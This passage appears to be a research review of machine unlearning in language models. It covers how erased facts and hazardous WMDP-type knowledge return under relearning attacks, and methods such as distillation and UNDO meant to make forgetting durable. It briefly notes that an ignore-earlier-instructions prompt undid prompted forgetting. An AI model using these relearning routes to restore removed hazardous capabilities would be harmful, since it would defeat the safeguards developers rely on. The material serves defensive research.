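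Research on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning treats the ability to learn as a separate requirement. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) calls this trainability, meaning that a protected model should learn a harmless dataset in about as many steps as an unprotected one. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representation Noising* after pushing a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, much as RMU does. They chose five tasks that the model did badly at first, all of which involve turning structured data into sentences. After one pass through the training data, the protected and unprotected models scored the same on four tasks and differed by 0.01 on the fifth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

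Giving both models the same amount of training makes this a fairer test of learning speed. But the test would not detect a model that started slowly and caught up before the end of the pass. The method also targeted harmful answers rather than a skill that other skills might build on.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, found possible signs of such a dependence. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on one subject while making it unlearn another, with one example to unlearn for every seven to learn. Unlearning usually helped the model learn the new subject. For example, unlearning dentistry raised the final maths score by 10.4% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. But the dentistry score was 4.5% lower when the model unlearned elementary science and 4.1% lower when it unlearned psychology.

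Elementary science is a plausible stepping stone to dentistry, but psychology is a less obvious one, and its effect almost disappeared in a larger model. Jiang and colleagues suspect their method had too few examples that clearly conflicted with dentistry. The first drop is also only about 1.7 percentage points. Because the model learned and unlearned at the same time, the experiment can't show whether a model that has already lost a subject is slower to learn another.

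A direct test could use the Vietnamese design of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. Researchers would teach a new skill to copies of the original model, the unlearned model and a control that was never taught the lost skill, and record how much training each needed. They would do this for at least two new skills, one that plausibly builds on the lost skill and one that doesn't. If the unlearned model learned both slowly, that would suggest general damage, while slowness on only the first would suggest that it had lost a prerequisite. If the control learned the first skill just as slowly as the unlearned model, the cause would be the missing skill itself rather than the way the researchers removed it.

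## Facts that return when other facts are taught

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the RMU model regained most of its biology score after retraining that included no biology, so most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. Researchers can test for such remaining knowledge by retraining a model on other material and then asking about the lost material, so that the retraining does not supply the answers.

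### The held-out-facts test

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts were independent, meaning that knowing one does not help in guessing another. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help someone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

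They define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose it dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the date, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year the model had learned. Formally,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't calculate this directly for a language model, so they use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in.

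Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts can bring back others because unlearning acted on all of them together. If unlearning mainly gave the model a general tendency not to produce answers of this kind, undoing that tendency for some facts should undo it for the rest.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three covered things Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill. The fourth contained random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

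Their main measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For the three datasets from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Harsher unlearning made little difference. On the event years, even RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25% left held-out accuracy high after retraining.

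The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much came back, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would still mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned.

### Ruling out ordinary learning

The argument fails if the retraining facts contain information about the held-out ones. To check this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance, so learning some birthdays barely helped it with the rest.

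Retraining also seems to make a model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. After gradient ascent and retraining, the model scored 69.0% on held-out biology questions, compared with 64.0% before unlearning. The retraining can't have added knowledge of the held-out facts, so part of the gain probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate allows for some of this, because the original model gets the same practice.

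They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only its lower layers, then froze those layers during unlearning, as Kaleem did. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they trained the model to keep some birthdays while forgetting others. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly restored accuracy on the rest to 83%.

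Ordinary unlearning of the birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model never taught the birthdays would have a rate of about 31%, so very little had come back after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found. Experiments on recently taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from the original training.

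But this exception is fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information.

Image classifiers provide a cleaner comparison because it is practical to retrain one from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers unlearn unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which classifiers often get wrong unless trained on them. Accuracy on these pictures fell to about 50%. Further training on only the retained pictures raised it to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods, while a classifier that had never seen the unusual pictures stayed at 50%. Practice with the task can't explain the difference, since both kinds of classifier had the same further training.

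### The form of a sentence matters more than its topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier benchmark had overstated the advantage of training on text about the same topic when restoring forgotten facts, because it gave the models different amounts of training on different kinds of text. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalised the number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of that advantage disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the character.

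Yoon and colleagues then compared topic and sentence form directly. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the date and place of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, and the other contained questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the test.

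| Training steps after unlearning | Names restored by other questions about the same authors | Names restored by the same question about other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

Questions about the same authors restored none of their names, even though the questions often contained them. A model that had never learned about the ten authors also stayed at 0% with either set of questions, so the names that returned had to come from what unlearning left behind. The sample is small, but the contrast is large. The result also shows that facts taught by fine-tuning can return, unlike most of Deeb and Roger's birthdays.

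The forgotten names return because unlearning suppressed them less than it suppressed the stock phrases that began answers to the test questions, such as "The full name of the author is". When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, without retraining. Training on other authors' names makes the stock phrases likely again, and the model then completes them with the forgotten names.

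If this account is right, rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning should help, because the model could no longer lower its score mainly by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning with reworded questions, training the model on the same-form set brought back no names. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors. This is good evidence that the unlearning resists this kind of retraining, but it doesn't establish that the names were removed.

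Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain statements, then retrained on multiple-choice questions about other facts, and the held-out facts came back. The statements and questions looked quite different, so sentence form can't fully explain the result, and something less visible than wording must also connect one fact to another.

### Dominant and minor components

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose that unlearning damages representations that many facts share. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing that fact, the idea of a capital, or the expectation that an answer follows "is". They compare the weight updates for different sentences and estimate that unlearning the French capital disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly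 as the French fact itself.

If unlearning disrupts representations that a fact shares with other facts, retraining on those other facts can repair the representations and make the forgotten fact usable again. Sondej and Yang found that retraining mostly reversed only the forgetting that happened after general prediction error had risen by more than 0.1%, while earlier forgetting tended to last. They suggest that Deeb and Roger saw so much recovery because their experiments allowed far more disruption.

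Xiao and colleagues measured this repair inside the network. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation between tokens in the forget set, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest. For each component they calculated

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·v / (hᵤ − hₒ)·v,

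where v is the component's direction and hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. A ratio of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change along that direction, and 0 means that the change remained.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, among other methods. A simplified linear model gives a reason. It predicts that the recovery ratio after n steps is about

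1 − exp(−cσ²n),

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover by the same proportion. Dominant components carry features that many texts share, so almost any similar text pushes them back towards their old values. Minor components carry details of particular examples, which other examples do little to restore.

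*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a related pattern in a small network that is easier to interpret. Training on unrelated material moved the weights almost directly back along the path unlearning took, rather than to a new solution.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective, so that unlearning acts more on the minor ones. They tested this method on held-out facts, both alone and combined with other techniques. The table starts with RMU and with MLP breaking, which disrupts the outputs of layers thought to store most facts. CIR is Sondej and Yang's method of filtering common representations out of each weight update, and SAM optimizes for weights where small changes have little effect. The unlearned models all scored between 20% and 33% before retraining.

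| Model | Cybersecurity after retraining | Biology after retraining | Event years after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for comparison (no unlearning or retraining) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

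CIR produced most of the improvement, and targeting minor components added a smaller amount. SAM did better on cybersecurity and worse on the other two sets. The methods had lowered scores by different amounts before retraining, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions of the model with nearly equal scores at that point. Adding the minor-component method to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Removing the same number of random or middle-ranking components instead gave little or no improvement over CIR alone, which supports the explanation.

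### Rising scores without returning facts

The held-out-facts test uses a rise in score as evidence that knowledge came back, but a score can rise for other reasons, such as the model's general recovery from damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had badly damaged a 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forget set by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so the model may simply have become able to answer questions again.

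In a 2026 experiment, six versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology by different methods were each trained on school maths problems. Biology scores rose in all six. In five of them, general knowledge changed by no more than about six points, mostly downwards, so general repair is an unlikely explanation. One of these, the RMU version, rose from 28% to 70% in biology, close to the original model's 73%. In the sixth, which had unlearned by gradient difference, biology rose from 26% to 54% and general knowledge from 25% to 55%, so general repair could explain the biology gain.

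Multiple-choice scores also measure only which option a model prefers, not whether it can explain or coherently state the answer. In the same experiment, two of the models wrote explanations after a different intervention, which removed one direction from their activations. When this had changed a model's answer, the explanation properly supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern.

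These percentages don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false, because much of the incoherence existed before the intervention. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their explanations supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time.

The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. A researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, or to the full text of each answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that retraining restored the original accuracy when the letters were scored, but did not produce a similar recovery when the full text was scored. Some of the gain on letters may come from learning how to pick an option, although the full text could also be a harder test of knowledge that the model still has.

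Some questions are also easy to guess. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions and found that retraining had raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. A model that learns from the retraining questions to prefer long answers would also do better on the held-out questions, even if the facts they test are independent.

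Deeb and Roger's recovery rate does not fully correct for guessing tricks, which help a model that has lost the facts more than one that still knows them. Comparison with a model that was never taught the facts would expose such tricks, but they ran that control only on the birthdays. Among facts learned in the original training, the event years probably provide the best evidence, because every option is a year, often within a few years of the right one, and answer length offers no clue. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the stronger comparison in a different kind of model, scoring recovery against a model retrained without the facts and then given the same update.

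### When nothing comes back

If accuracy on held-out facts recovers a lot while a never-taught control stays near chance, this shows that unlearning had left those facts in the weights. But a small recovery is much harder to interpret.

A model may fail to recover forgotten facts because unlearning has broken it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent a 6-billion-parameter model 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent, and then briefly retrained it on the forgotten material. At a low learning rate, accuracy on that material fell from 79% to 9%, then returned to 80% after retraining. At a higher rate, it fell to zero and recovered only to 2%, but accuracy on the retained material also stayed at 2%, which showed that the model had collapsed generally rather than successfully removed the material.

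Unlearning could also hide each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge hidden this way, since restoring some facts would not restore the others. This matters for the minor-component method, which deliberately concentrates on what is specific to each example. Its low scores could mean that the facts are gone, or that each must be restored separately. Xiao and colleagues also trained the unlearned model to match the original's internal activations, and accuracy on the held-out facts rose by only 3 to 4 points, but this training also used only the other facts. A relearning test on the held-out facts themselves, with a never-taught control, could distinguish between the two explanations.

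The test also doesn't work for most skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another. A model retrained on half of a set of programming exercises should improve on the other half whether or not it could program before. The same is true of multiplication or a language, where the skill consists of applying what was learned from some examples to others. Testing for these skills therefore requires a control model that was never taught them.

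## Korean and multiplication: copying a model that never learned them

With small models, it is practical to train a control that was never taught a particular language or branch of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues trained such controls for Korean and for multiplication and division. They compared other models with these controls, and also trained models to copy them, to find out whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned a skill has really lost it.

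### Two pairs of skills

In the language setting, every model had 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, while the control trained on 1 billion tokens of English. The researchers aimed to remove Korean and keep English, and they measured ability in each language by the model's prediction loss on new text.

The arithmetic models have about 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The control got more English text in place of multiplication and division. The reference model answered 87.5% of addition and subtraction questions correctly and 86.75% of multiplication and division questions.

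These are modest versions of the skills. The reference model predicted English poorly, with a loss of 4.94, or a perplexity of about 140. The multiplication questions used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, so a model could memorise the answers to all 400 possible pairs without learning a general method.

### Copying the control

Lee and colleagues started with a copy of the reference model, which knew Korean. They gave it English and Korean text and trained it to assign each possible next token the same probability as the control did. This is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

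KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers also trained a student that started from random weights to copy the same outputs. In both settings, the divergence fell close to zero for both students.

They then trained the two students and the control on the missing skill for 500 steps. For Korean this was about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's original training. They repeated the training at ten learning rates and took the best result at each step.

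| Model | Starting weights | Outputs before relearning | Relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student from the reference model | Already trained on the skill | Almost identical to the control's | Fast |
| Student from random weights | Random | Almost identical to the control's | About the same as the control |
| Never-taught control | Random | Those of a model without the skill | Slow |

The student from the reference model learned both Korean and arithmetic faster than the student from random weights at every learning rate. In the earlier notation, C2 was well below C1 for the first student and about equal to C1 for the second. The skill was suppressed in the first and absent from the second, a difference that would hardly have shown up in a test of their outputs. No model learned Korean from random weights in this comparison, so we can't estimate C0 or tell how much knowing English helped.

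### Why identical outputs can hide different contents

Distillation changes weights only to bring the student's outputs closer to the control's. Once the outputs match, the gradient is close to zero, and training has no further effect on any Korean features that remain. The student from the reference model could match the control by no longer using those features to predict, and later training on Korean could reconnect them. The student from random weights was also trained on Korean text, but to copy the predictions of a model that had never learned Korean, so there was little pressure on it to develop such features.

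Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a simple version of this. They write a model's output as f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) contains the model's internal features for an input x and W is the final layer. Suppose one training step on an example xᵢ changes only W. The output for any other input x then changes by

−η (φ(xᵢ) · φ(x)) gᵢ,

where η is the step size and gᵢ measures how the loss on xᵢ depends on the output. Two models with identical outputs have the same gᵢ. They still agree after the step only if φ(xᵢ) · φ(x), which measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap, is also the same in both. If a model has kept features that relate one Korean sentence to another, a single Korean example can therefore improve its predictions for other sentences more than it would improve the control's. The proof covers changes to the final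 layer only, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained all the weights.

According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, scoring an unlearning method by how closely the resulting model's outputs match those of a model never taught the skill can even reward leftover knowledge. Deciding how close the match must be is also hard. Zhou found that models trained the same way but with different random seeds differed by more than the margin chosen in advance for calling two models equivalent.

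### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

A developer who already had a model that never learned the skill would not need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using models unlearned by ordinary methods (gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU) as teachers. They then trained a new network of the same size, starting from random weights, on each teacher's outputs.

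The teacher may still have Korean in its weights, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Maximum-entropy unlearning raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to what a model would get by giving every token the same probability. Such outputs contain almost no information about which Korean words follow which. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99, so the student could still learn English from the teacher.

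The students relearned the lost skills much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as the control. Distillation slowed relearning least for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly and had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the maximum entropy teacher. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the quality of the teacher. A student can learn some multiplication from a teacher that sometimes gets it right, and it also picks up the teacher's errors in addition.

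These figures also suggest that Korean is easier to separate from English than multiplication and division are from addition and subtraction. Maximum entropy hardly affected English but lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction by 8 percentage points. Korean and English use different scripts and mostly different words, while all four operations use the same digits and similar word problems. The comparison is only rough, because the models differ in size and English was measured by loss but arithmetic by accuracy.

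Distillation into a fresh network takes less labelling than filtering does. Filtering requires classifying all of the original training data, whereas the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of it. Distillation doesn't save computing time, since the student trained for as many steps as the original model.

A teacher can also lack a skill only because of its prompt. *DUET* (2026) prompts a teacher to behave as if it had forgotten the Harry Potter books, then trains a model to copy it. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions largely undid the teacher's forgetting but had little effect on the distilled model. Distilled forgetting can therefore survive a change of prompt, which is a weaker test than relearning.

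### UNDO: damage and repair

A fresh network has to relearn everything, including the skills the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed contains the unlearned model's weights and N contains random weights like those of an untrained network. The mixing coefficient α sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is a fresh random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the setting used to compare UNDO with other methods, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains noise at 6% of the usual scale.

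To repair the network, the researchers train it to copy the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model. They stop when it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the skill to be kept, or after one pass through the original training data. They measure how well the forgetting lasts by

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the lost skill after relearning, for the UNDO model, the model that only went through unlearning, and the never-taught control. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing, and 1 means that it matched the control.

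More damage made the forgetting more durable but the repair longer. In the language setting, the trade-off was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 already helped. In arithmetic, meaningful improvement required an α of at least 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work, so the damage seems to matter more than the randomness.

At its strongest, UNDO matched the control's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining and labels for 0.01% of the data. It also withstood long relearning better than Lee and colleagues' versions of SAM and Representation Noising, two methods designed to resist relearning. The saving is useful, but UNDO still takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning.

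### What the damage does to general ability

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. They shrank its weights by a quarter and added no noise. This consistently slowed relearning, whether they first unlearned with maximum entropy or RMU. However, UNDO lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, so it balanced durable forgetting and general knowledge only about as well as the other methods. In the small models, it had been clearly better.

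The model lost much more general knowledge as the damage increased. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, the model scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, which is chance, at α = 0.6. That last setting had worked well in the small models.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. At α = 0.6, the small models needed about 35% of their original data for language and 20% for arithmetic, which for Gemma would be about 700 billion and 400 billion tokens. The explanation is plausible, but they did not have the computing power to test it.

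It is also uncertain how well the repaired networks can learn. They relearned their retained skills, so the damage did not leave the small models unable to learn. But the researchers did not teach them an unrelated new skill, so some of the slower relearning could come from general damage rather than from losing Korean or multiplication. The repair also stops based on a single score, and *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can keep its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities.

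Dolgova and colleagues tested ordinary unlearning more directly, though in image classifiers. They used eight methods to remove the influence of 20% of the training images, then froze each network's features and trained only a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. A network retrained without the deleted images reached 90.3% accuracy, about the same as the original network's 89.7%. The unlearned networks ranged from 89.7% down to 75.5%, and those missing more of the retrained network's features generally did worse. Several unlearning methods therefore harmed later learning, even though leaving the images out of training did not. The best-scoring unlearned network's features differed from the retrained network's about as much as the original's did, so it may have avoided harm by changing little.

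*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) resets part of a network to remove chosen classes, repairs the rest by copying the network's earlier outputs on retained data, and then continues to teach it new classes. Unlike UNDO, it never uses the teacher's outputs on the forget set, so those outputs cannot transfer the unwanted skill.

### Can a skill pass through unrelated text?

A teacher model's outputs on harmless text may still carry some of an unwanted skill. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs on unrelated material. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with skills in *Beyond Owls*. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which took 50,000 examples. They then removed digits and words related to the task from word lists and ordinary instructions, and trained a student from the same base model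 to copy the teacher's next-word probabilities on that text.

The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the right answers, while the student's explained 38% and a simple linear formula explained 27%. The transfer failed when the student was trained on only the teacher's output words instead of its probabilities. But for counting letters in a phrase, which the base model could already do a little, training on the words alone raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

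This is a possible weakness in UNDO, because the student is a damaged copy of the teacher and learns from the teacher's full probabilities. However, the teachers in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments had not unlearned the skill, so the experiments don't test whether unlearning keeps a suppressed skill from affecting outputs on other text.

A fresh network may be safer, but this is also disputed. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account by the original study's first author, cites evidence that subliminal learning works only when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two need not share starting weights, training data, model size or architecture. That finding concerns preferences rather than skills. Still, the fresh students' slow relearning is better evidence that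 little Korean passed to them than their random starting weights are.

### Whether removal can be cheap

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* is pessimistic about finding a low-compute method that survives determined retraining. It argues that networks learn weights that support many behaviours at once, rather than storing each skill in a separate module, so removing a skill means rebuilding much of that shared structure. On this view, enough damage to the network is necessary but not sufficient, and the amount needed depends on the skill, the model's size and how long it trained.

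Dolgova and colleagues' theory partly supports this view. They constructed a dataset in which a shortcut always predicts the right answer. A second feature predicts the right answer in most of the data but the wrong one in a small group, and these two effects cancel. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A network retrained without the small group relies on the second feature instead, so matching it requires learning something new as well as removing something old. In their analysis, gradient ascent eventually reached the right balance, but in some conditions it needed almost as much training as starting from scratch.

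More damage does not guarantee removal either. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a measure based on the alignment between the forget and retain sets predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than how far unlearning moves the weights. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) aim to make relearning as slow as possible, and they mix random weights into the network at every unlearning step rather than once, as UNDO does. Their method resisted relearning better than earlier ones, but if a model relearned a skill more slowly than a control that was never taught it, that would be a sign of general damage.

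The prospects are better for material added by fine-tuning. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, move a fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, then briefly retrain it on the retain set. If fine-tuning is approximately linear, the resulting weights are

θ₀ + ρ(θᵣ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the fine-tuned model, θᵣ is the never-taught one and ρ is the fraction by which the weights moved back. The change therefore points towards the never-taught model without anyone having to train it. Luong and Chen discard the damaged model and use the change in its predictions to estimate what the never-taught model would output. They then train the original model to copy that estimate. On facts about invented authors, the result was on average 3.7 times closer to the never-taught model than the next-best method's, and it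 stayed close under relearning attacks.

This may seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' central result, since both papers train a model that had the knowledge to copy the outputs of one that didn't. The difference is probably in how the models learned it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and Luong and Chen prove that in the linear approximation, matching the never-taught model's outputs also recovers its weights. Lee and colleagues' reference model learned Korean and English together from random weights, so the approximation is unlikely to hold, and no earlier version of the model knew English without Korean.

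## Chess models that never learned, or were made to forget, how to answer a check

Lee and colleagues did not measure C0, the amount of training needed to learn from random weights, in their experiments with Korean. Marosi and Antal measured C0, C1 and C2 for one small chess skill, answering a check. A player's king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. The player must then move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the line of attack, and any other move is illegal. A program can list the legal replies in any position, so a model is easy to score exactly.

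### Reading the replies without learning to predict them

The models are transformers that read a game as a list of moves, with one token per move, and predict the next move. Marosi and Antal trained them on games from the chess site Lichess between players rated 1,500 or higher. Training normally corrects the model's prediction of every move. To withhold the skill of answering a check, the researchers turned off this correction wherever the player to move was in check, which is 7.1% of all tokens. The model still read these moves because it needed them to follow the rest of the game.

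This withholds less than cutting the material out, because a model may still form useful representations of text that it reads but never has to predict, as Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

A model that has trained for longer is usually better at everything, so Marosi and Antal compare models at equal background loss, which is the average prediction error on all moves except answers to check. In ordinary training, background loss closely predicts a model's score on a particular skill, whatever the model's size or random seed. Two models with the same background loss are about equally good at the rest of chess, so a difference in how they answer checks should come from the withheld examples.

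### What the rest of chess teaches

The models that were never taught to answer a check already had much of the skill. In check positions, a model with 64 million parameters gave 44% of its probability to legal moves and 48% to moves that would have been legal if there had been no check. It mostly failed to account for the check, but it ranked the legal replies well. When there were at least two legal replies, the one it ranked highest was the human player's move 63.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a fully trained model and 30.4% for a random choice.

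The model may have learned this by reading the replies, even though it didn't have to predict them. To rule that out, Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurs, about 9% of the total. They tested these models on pairs of boards where the same piece could make the same two moves. On each board, one move answered the check and the other left the king under attack, but the legal move on one board was the illegal move on the other. A model that always preferred the same move would therefore get one board wrong. Models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on their size, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

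Much of this knowledge probably comes from pins. A pinned piece shields its king from attack and cannot legally move, so a player has to avoid exposing the king even when not in check. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a different chess model mostly followed the rules in positions unlike any in its training. On unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece. The rule against exposing the king therefore carries over to new positions well, though not perfectly.

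Marosi and Antal estimated how much the rest of the games contribute. If training keeps a fraction f of the replies to check, their theory predicts that the log odds of a legal reply, as against one that leaves the king attacked, change by

ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

relative to a fully trained model with the same background loss. Here τ, which they call corpus support, measures what the rest of the games teach about the skill as a proportion of what the skill's own examples teach. When they also withheld the targets on related boards, where a move would expose a king that wasn't yet in check, τ fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by only 33% or 19%.

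Corpus support also fell as training went on, from about 0.15 to 0.015 in a model with 9.7 million parameters. Over that period, the fully trained model's odds of a legal reply grew fivefold, while the never-taught model's grew only one and a half times, so the never-taught model fell further behind even as it improved. Judging by the scores alone, a reader would conclude that withholding the examples works better in more advanced models.

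### What it costs to learn the skill later

The researchers then restored the missing targets and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave 60% of its probability to legal moves when in check. A network with random weights needed 118 million tokens at the smallest size, 93 million at 24 million parameters and 110 million at 64 million. Never-taught models, started from the most advanced checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of each run, needed 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens required from scratch. The smallest needed about seven training steps, or 0.93 million tokens. Since 7.1% of tokens are replies to check, it saw roughly 66,000 replies, compared with more than 8 million from scratch.

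These percentages exclude 50 preparatory steps. The saved checkpoints did not include the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, so Marosi and Antal spent 20 steps rebuilding them without changing the weights. They then spent 30 steps raising the learning rate while training on other positions. Counting these steps raises the percentages to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The lower figures are better estimates of how much material on the skill the model needs, and the higher ones of how much training someone would have to run.

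Even the lower figures are upper estimates of the material needed, because a model that reaches 60% within a few steps may not need much of its last large batch. Such models usually needed fewer tokens with smaller batches. However, 60% is below full competence, since fully trained models gave 85% to 91% of their probability to legal moves at the first check of a game. The most advanced never-taught models started at roughly 37% to 48%, so the returning examples only had to add about 12 to 23 percentage points, although one model reached 73% after eight steps.

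### A rule with scrambled answers

To separate a general readiness to learn from a head start on this skill, Marosi and Antal taught the models a control rule in which a fixed permutation replaces the right moves with other moves. The rule is just as regular but unrelated to keeping the king safe. Models starting from random weights needed 1.03 to 1.13 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule, so it was only slightly harder.

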